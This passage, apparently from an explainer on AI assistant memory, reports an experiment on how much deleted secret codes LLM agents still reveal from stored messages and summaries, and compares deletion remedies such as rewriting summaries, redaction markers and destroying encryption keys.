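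Before any deletion, the models leaked far more codes from exact messages than from key facts. Gemma 3 12B revealed 73 per cent of the codes from exact messages and 29 per cent from key facts. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Storing key facts instead of exact messages reduced correct answers about the user by only about 5 percentage points. But a random code is the kind of detail that a summary drops. Recall of facts that could be paraphrased hardly changed, so a summary would probably protect Dana's travel plans much less than it protected the codes.

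The researchers then deleted the codes and asked again. Their forgetting residue score is the share of codes that the agent still reveals, measured separately for each tier $t$ of its memory (original messages or summaries). They report the worst tier:

$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max_t \text{FRS}_t$$

A score of 0.21 means the agent still revealed 21 per cent of the codes from the leakier tier. The table gives these scores as percentages.

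| What the system deleted | Gemma, exact messages | Gemma, key facts | GPT-4o mini, exact messages | GPT-4o mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 21 | 70 | 20 |
| The code in the original message | 0 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| The code in the original and the summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the memory used key facts, deleting the original made no detectable difference. The design almost guarantees this, because the agent apparently answered from the summaries, which the deletion didn't touch. More usefully, all three ways of cleaning the summaries worked: rewriting them from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every copy, and replacing it with a redaction marker.

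The test also shows an advantage of exact records, since a system that stores only the original messages has fewer copies to find and delete. If it also stores extracted facts, as An recommends, it must delete from both the messages and the facts.

The zeros are weaker evidence about ordinary facts. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and both the deletion and the scoring depended on finding an exact code. A search for "16 March" would miss a note that Dana is away "in the middle of the month". Chen and colleagues also didn't test what embeddings or caches retained. Embeddings can hold details of wording, as Kwon showed by recovering hedges from them with a simple classifier.

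### What each remedy leaves behind

The last remedy in this table, destroying an encryption key, wasn't part of the experiment.

| Remedy | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Erase only the original | Notes, summaries, embeddings, snapshots and caches |
| Erase the original and rewrite the summaries | Copies that the system doesn't know came from it |
| Remove the text from every copy | Paraphrases that the search misses, and backups |
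| Replace the text with a redaction marker | The fact that something was there, and clues in nearby messages |
| Destroy the record's encryption key | The encrypted text, and any readable copies made earlier |

Deleting a record by destroying its encryption key suits an append-only log best. The system encrypts each record with a separate key and calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text. When Dana asks for a deletion, the system destroys that record's key, which makes the record unreadable without changing any hash. However, a backup copy of the key would undo the deletion, and accidentally losing a key would destroy a record she wanted to keep. One key for all her records would be simpler to manage, but destroying it to delete the Lisbon trip would delete all her other records too.

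A redaction marker helps the assistant describe the past accurately. If Dana later asks whether she ever mentioned Lisbon, "You never told me about a trip" would be false. If the marker records only that she requested a deletion, the assistant can answer, "I deleted some of your records at your request, so I can't tell." But anyone else using her account can also learn from this answer that she had something deleted.
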